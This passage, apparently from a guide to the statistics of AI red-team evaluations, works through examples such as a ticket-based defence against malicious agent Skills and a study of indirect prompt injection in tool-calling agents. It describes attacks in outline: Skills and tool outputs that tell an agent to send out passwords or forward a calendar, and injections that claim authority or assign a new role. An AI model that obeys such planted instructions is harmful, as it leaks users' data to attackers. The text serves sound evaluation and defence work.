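The choice of unit can decide whether a new defence appears to beat an existing one. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tested a defence for agents that load Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts written by other people. A malicious Skill might tell the agent to email a requested report and also a file of passwords. Before each task, a language model proposes a "ticket" that specifies what data may be sent, how much and to whom. A program without a language model then checks every outgoing message against the ticket.

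The main comparison is with an allow-list, which permits messages to any approved recipient. The researchers ran malicious Skills in four combinations of agent software and language model. They used only Skills whose hidden instruction an agent had tried to carry out at least once in an earlier test without a defence. The results were:

| Measure | No defence | Allow-list | RuntimeTickets | p-value, allow-list against RuntimeTickets |
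|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all runs | 27.5% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 0.03 (Fisher) |
| Successful attacks, only runs in which the agent attempted the harmful message | 100% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.007 (Fisher) |
| Malicious Skills with at least one unauthorised message delivered | 90.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 0.06 (sign test) |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 6 successes in 38 runs with the allow-list and none in 38 with RuntimeTickets. Fisher's test treats these as 76 independent runs, but they come from only 11 malicious Skills. The runs are paired because the same Skills appear under both defences, and clustered because each Skill appears in up to four combinations.

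The second row leaves out runs in which the agent never tried to send the harmful message. Leaving them out makes sense for judging how well the gate blocks messages, but only 8 runs remain with the allow-list, and they still include repeats of the same Skills.

The sign test in the third row counts each Skill once. Five Skills got a message past the allow-list but not past RuntimeTickets, and none did the reverse, so the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five changed outcomes.

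The tests also differ in which runs they include and which messages they count. The run-level analysis includes only runs in which the agent software finished normally, and counts messages that went to the attacker's chosen address or contained planted decoy data. The Skill-level analysis includes unfinished runs and counts any unauthorised message that reached a recipient. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two measures directly, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole change from 0.03 to 0.06 to the repeats.

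They write that the Skill-level analysis follows a plan they fixed before seeing any results, but they don't say whether the Fisher tests were also planned in advance. The main text reports only the Fisher p-values for this comparison, and the 0.06 appears in an appendix. For a claim about malicious Skills in general, the Skill-level result deserves more weight because it has the right unit and the researchers planned it.

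That doesn't make the defence doubtful. The same sign test gives p = 0.002 for RuntimeTickets against no defence. The design also makes it hard for RuntimeTickets to do worse than the allow-list, because a ticket can only add restrictions to the list of approved recipients. It is reasonable to believe that the tickets stop attacks that the allow-list lets through, but the statistical evidence comes from five Skills. A follow-up with more Skills would be more informative than rerunning the same 11.

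### When is Fisher's test still right?

Fisher's test is appropriate if the team draws its attacks independently and runs each one once, in one condition. Forty different prompts aren't always independent. If an expert writes them as variations on five ideas, prompts that share an idea will tend to succeed or fail together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as a single unit. In one of its measurements, treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

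Fisher's test also works for repeated runs of one fixed prompt, as long as the claim is only about that prompt. Suppose a jailbreak is circulating online and a company wants to know whether an update makes its model more resistant to it. The company can run the prompt 20 times on each version, starting a new conversation each time. *From Prompts to Constructs (2025)* accepts that such responses may be independent draws from what the model would produce, but warns against treating them like answers from different people. If the jailbreak succeeds 6 times on the old version and once on the new one, the p-value of 0.091 is valid for that jailbreak, but not for jailbreaks in general.

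The right unit can also depend on how a developer reports its results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a safety report in which the developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 prompts. With the prompt as the unit, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the developer didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. In one flagged case, the problem appeared in about half of the responses, so counting all five as failures would overstate the rate. A red team that repeats its attacks should publish the number of successes for each prompt, so that readers can test claims about either prompts or responses.

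## What does a significant or non-significant result show?

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, not only on the null hypothesis. These include the assumptions that the runs are independent and that nobody picked this p-value because it was small. A p-value of 0.01 means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, is false.

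Before attributing a small p-value to its defence, a team therefore has to rule out the other explanations. The plan for the running example does much of this with random assignment, a fixed judge and a fixed stopping rule. A p-value of 0.05 or less would then be good evidence that the defence changed this model's ASR for attacks like these, and the counts would show whether it rose or fell.

### Common misreadings

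*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret such results. The studies had more than 15,000 participants, and misreadings were common in every group. Some of the surveys also had errors in their answer keys.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though it is often misread that way. In the running example, p = 0.091 doesn't mean that there is a 9.1% chance that the defence does nothing.

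That probability depends on how many of the tested defences work. Suppose a team tests 100 defences with 20 runs per condition, and attacks succeed 30% of the time without a defence. Ten of the defences cut the rate to 5%, and the other 90 do nothing. With 45% power, the test detects four or five of the ten. Each useless defence has about a 1.25% chance of looking significantly better, so the 90 together add about one false positive. About one in five of the significant improvements is therefore false, although every p-value is at or below 0.05. If only one of the 100 defences works, almost three quarters of the significant improvements are expected to be false.

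After a significant result, the chance that a repeat experiment would also be significant can be well below 1 − p. If the team had 7 successes in 20 attempts against 1 in 20, p would be 0.044. Even if the true rates were exactly 35% and 5%, a second experiment of the same size would be significant only about 59% of the time.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. Comparing 1,500 successes in 5,000 runs with 1,408 in 5,000 gives a p-value of about 0.045, nearly the same as comparing 7 in 20 with 1 in 20. But the attack success rate falls by less than 2 percentage points in the first case and by 30 in the second. Han gives effect sizes for this reason. Forging a message's origin significantly weakened the protection from strong warning labels (p = 0.022), but it didn't cancel their overall benefit. With genuine origins, those labels cut the rate at which agents went along with the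 attack by 56 to 61 percentage points.

### What to report with the p-value

The raw counts come first, because readers can recalculate everything else from them. For years, journals have asked for estimates and intervals. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* quotes the American Psychological Association's advice to base conclusions on estimates and intervals "wherever possible", and similar advice from medical editors.

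For a single ASR, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends Wilson's interval, based on simulations with 15 to 100 observations. It contains every true rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, where θ rather than p̂ determines the standard error. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

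Unlike the usual Wald interval, the Wilson interval never includes negative rates and doesn't have zero width when p̂ is 0. In the running example, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 14.5% to 51.9% without the defence and from 0.9% to 23.6% with it. These intervals overlap, but that doesn't show that the rates are equal, so the team needs an interval for the difference between them.

In 1998, the statistician Robert Newcombe compared eleven such intervals. According to the CBU statistics Wiki, he found the simplest one biased when the difference is close to zero or to ±1. He recommended a method based on Wilson's limits, which NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a software manual, also describes. If d is the observed difference p₁ − p₂, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits of each rate, the limits for the difference are

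lower = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

For the running example, the lower limit is 0.25 − √(0.155² + 0.186²) = 0.008, and the upper limit is 0.25 + √(0.219² + 0.041²) = 0.473.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without defence | 30% | 14.5% to 51.9% (Wilson) |
| ASR with defence | 5% | 0.9% to 23.6% (Wilson) |
| Difference | 25 points | 1 to 47 points (Newcombe) |
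| Odds ratio | 8.1 | 0.80 to 394 (central) |

The difference is usually the easiest of these measures to use in a decision. The odds ratio belongs in the report because Fisher's test is based on it, but readers may take the odds ratio of 8.1 to mean that attacks were 8.1 times as likely to succeed without the defence, when they were 6 times as likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates only if both rates are low. For rates of 2% and 0.5%, for example, the odds ratio is 4.1 and the ratio of the rates is 4.0.

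### When the interval and the test disagree

The Newcombe interval excludes zero, which suggests that the defence works, but Fisher's p-value is 0.091. Both calculations are correct. Newcombe's interval is approximate and does not guarantee its nominal 95% coverage, while Fisher's test is conservative, so the two can give different results, as the chi-squared and Fisher's tests did.

The team pre-specified Fisher's test as its primary analysis, and the result was not significant, so it can't claim a significant effect. Basing that claim on the interval instead would amount to switching tests after seeing the data. The team should still report the interval, and can mention that the lower limit is barely above zero.

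The team can also avoid the conflict by planning an interval that always agrees with its test. Fay and Hunsberger review the "melded" interval, which is compatible with Fisher's one-sided tests and therefore with the central two-sided version. For the running example, the melded interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 51 points, so it includes zero, as it must when p is 0.091.

### Does a non-significant result mean that nothing differs?

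OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. AISI didn't report a significance test, but the counts are the same as for the two versions of Mythos Preview, so Fisher's test again gives p = 0.37. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −12 to 60 percentage points, so the data are compatible with GPT-5.5 being slightly better and with Mythos Preview being far better. The p-value therefore doesn't show that the two models are equally capable.

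Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported an earlier, even closer comparison, with 2 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for the earlier Mythos Preview. The p-value is 1, the highest possible, but the interval still runs from −26 to 44 points. The ten attempts per model add very little to the article's other evidence for its headline, which includes GPT-5.5's better results on a range of smaller hacking tasks.

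A real difference can also stay hidden when both models score near the limit of a test. The research group Epoch AI describes this happening with GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. Both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, so neither could do much better than the other. Harder benchmarks later showed large gaps. Similarly, if a red team's attacks are too weak to beat either model, no attack will succeed against either, however much the models differ in their resistance to stronger attacks.

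### How to show that two rates are similar

A team may want to show that two conditions are about equally safe, perhaps so that a company can replace an expensive filter with a cheap one. Greenland and colleagues point out that researchers can test whether an effect lies within a specified range, not only whether it is zero, and an equivalence test does this.

The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would accept, such as 10 percentage points. It then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level. One tests the hypothesis that the cheap filter's ASR is at least 10 points higher, and the other that it is at least 10 points lower. If the team rejects both, it concludes that the difference is smaller than 10 points. In practice, it can check whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because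 it leaves 5% on each side, which matches the level of each test.

Showing equivalence takes many runs. If both filters let through 1 attack in 20, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% Newcombe interval runs from −15 to 15 points, so the team couldn't claim equivalence within 10 points. If both true rates are 10%, the team needs roughly 155 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin. About 110 are enough if it only has to show that the cheap filter isn't 10 points worse. The margin belongs in the plan, because a team that has already seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

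### Reading a series of tests

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) is a good example of how a series of p-values can mislead. The study tested an AI agent that calls tools in sequence, such as a calendar and then an address book. An attacker hides an instruction in one tool's output, for example to forward the calendar to an outside address. Rashidi tried 20 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini and moved the hidden instruction from the first tool's output to the second, and so on up to the fifth.

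| Position of the instruction | Runs in which the agent reached it | Successes in 20 runs | p-value against the previous position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | None |

(Rashidi gives the first p-value as 0.023. The exact value is 0.0225. The same scenarios appear at every position, and a paired test gives 0.039.)

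Only the first drop is significant, but that doesn't show that the ASR stopped falling after position 2. The observed rate fell from 20% to 10% and then to zero. From position 2 to position 3, the Newcombe interval runs from a rise of 13 points to a drop of 33 points, so the true drop could be almost as large as the 40 points observed in the first step. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%, Rashidi would have needed about 220 runs at each position.

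Rashidi says the non-significant steps are non-significant because agents finished the task before they reached the instruction, not because the model resisted more. But Fisher's test uses only the counts, so the reason for a drop can't affect its p-value. The explanation also doesn't fit the table's results for the step from position 2 to 3. Agents reached the instruction equally often at both positions, so the whole decline came from runs in which they reached it but didn't follow it. Reaching the instruction less often does explain much of the first drop, which is the significant one.

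The same study contains a large difference that may look non-significant because nobody tested it. Rashidi also varied the wording of the instruction at position 1. Attacks succeeded 15 times in 20 when the instruction gave the agent a new role, 12 when it claimed authority, 11 when it sounded helpful and 5 when it was neutral. The abstract describes this range, from 25% to 75%, as not significant. However, Rashidi compared the other wordings only with the authority version, and the p-value of 0.054 is for 12 against 5. Comparing the highest with the lowest, 15 against 5, gives p = 0.004, or 0.023 after a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs. This comparison is exploratory because it was chosen after seeing the results, but it is a reason to doubt that wording has little effect.

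### What zero successes rule out

No attack succeeded at positions 4 and 5, or at any position against Claude Haiku 4.5, which Rashidi tested in the same way. After 0 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9% by the one-sided 95% limit. The upper limit is 16.1% for Rashidi's two-sided Wilson interval and 16.8% for the exact two-sided interval. These are higher because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error rate at the upper end instead of 5%. A report should state which limit it uses.

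This uncertainty matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 13.9% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 53% chance of at least one success. The team needs 59 runs without a success to push the one-sided limit below 5%, 299 to push it below 1%, and 2,995 to push it below 0.1%.

The limit also depends on which runs tested the model's resistance. At positions 4 and 5 together, the agent reached the hidden instruction only five times. If those five runs were independent, the model could follow such instructions up to 45% of the time. Claude Haiku called no tools in 9 of its 20 runs at position 1, so at most 11 tested its resistance, which gives a limit of 24%. Rashidi warns that Haiku's ASR might rise if a deployment forced it to use its tools.

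### How many verdicts would change the conclusion?

In the running example, one more success on the undefended model would lower the p-value from 0.091 to 0.044. Researchers call such results fragile. The fragility index of a significant result is the smallest number of changed outcomes that would make it non-significant. Rashidi's 12 against 4 has an index of 1, because 12 against 5 gives p = 0.054. GPT-4o-mini's 12 successes against Claude Haiku's 0 have an index of 5.

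A result with an index of 1 can still be correct. In small experiments, changing one outcome can move any p-value near 0.05 across that threshold, so the index partly repeats what the p-value and the counts already show. It's useful because a team can compare it with the number of wrong verdicts it expects. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the team should expect two errors in 40 responses. If the index is 1, people should check every response without knowing which condition it came from.

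Rashidi's study came close to such a problem. A bug in the scoring program produced five false successes, one of them in the experiment on position, and Rashidi corrected them before the analysis. The p-value for the comparison between positions 1 and 2 would have been 0.054 with one extra success at position 2, or 0.0095 with one extra at position 1.

### How judge errors distort the result

The effect of judge errors depends on whether the error rates are the same in both conditions. If they are, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected ASR implies that the expected measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. If a judge recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes, true rates of 30% and 5% become expected measured rates of 31% and 13.5%, so the difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 17.5. The team would then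 need about 99 runs per condition for 80% power, instead of 43. If the defence does nothing, the expected difference is still zero.

If a judge's errors differ between conditions, they can produce a significant result even when the conditions don't truly differ. Arawjo simulated many kinds of biased judges and found that running standard tests on their raw scores produced too many false positives. Researchers often justify using raw scores by citing a high Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the judge and human raters beyond what chance would produce. For success-or-failure verdicts, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small systematic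 bias is easier to detect when the judge makes little random error.

One of Arawjo's examples uses 860 real essays on four topics. Six language models rated each essay, and their average agreed fairly well with trained human raters (kappa = 0.66). A test on the models' scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for all 860 essays gave p = 0.47. The models had rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low, which was enough to create the difference.

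Arawjo's software package, evalstats, corrects for such bias with a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every response, and people score a random sample from each condition. For an ASR, the basic correction is

corrected ASR = judge's ASR on all runs + (human ASR − judge's ASR on the sample)

Suppose a team makes 400 runs per condition, and the judge's ASRs are 30% without the defence and 15% with it. People check 50 runs from each condition. Without the defence, the judge counted five failed attacks as successes and missed one success, so the correction is −4/50, or −8 points. With the defence, it missed four successes, so the correction is +8 points. The corrected ASRs are 22% and 23%, and the defence's apparent benefit disappears. The margin of error for the difference also grows from about 6 points to about 13, because the correction rests on only 50 runs per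 condition. A team that corrected the ASRs but kept the old margin would overstate its precision.

In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of 30 human-scored essays per topic, the corrected test was significant in 5% of them.

The method requires the people who check the responses to be right, and the red team can't use the same responses to improve the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per condition and sets a minimum of 15. For success-or-failure data, only corrected versions of two t-tests have been tested in simulations so far. There is no corrected chi-squared test yet, and Arawjo hasn't validated the intervals for a difference between independent groups.

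A judge that makes no errors in 30 checked responses could still have a true error rate of 9.5%, which is larger than many ASRs. With only 40 responses, as in the running example, the simplest solution is for people to score all of them.

### How to word the conclusion

If the team had recorded 7 successes without the defence and none with it, it could write:

"Attacks succeeded in 7 of 20 runs without the defence and in none of 20 with it, a difference of 35 percentage points (95% melded interval 8 to 59). Our pre-specified two-sided Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.008. We conclude that the defence lowers the success rate of attacks like these on this version of the model. The true success rate with the defence could still be as high as 14%."

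For the actual counts in the running example, it could write:

"Attacks succeeded in 6 of 20 runs without the defence and in 1 of 20 with it, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% melded interval −3 to 51). Our pre-specified two-sided Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.091, so we can't conclude that the defence changes the success rate. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to a slight increase. The experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 5%."
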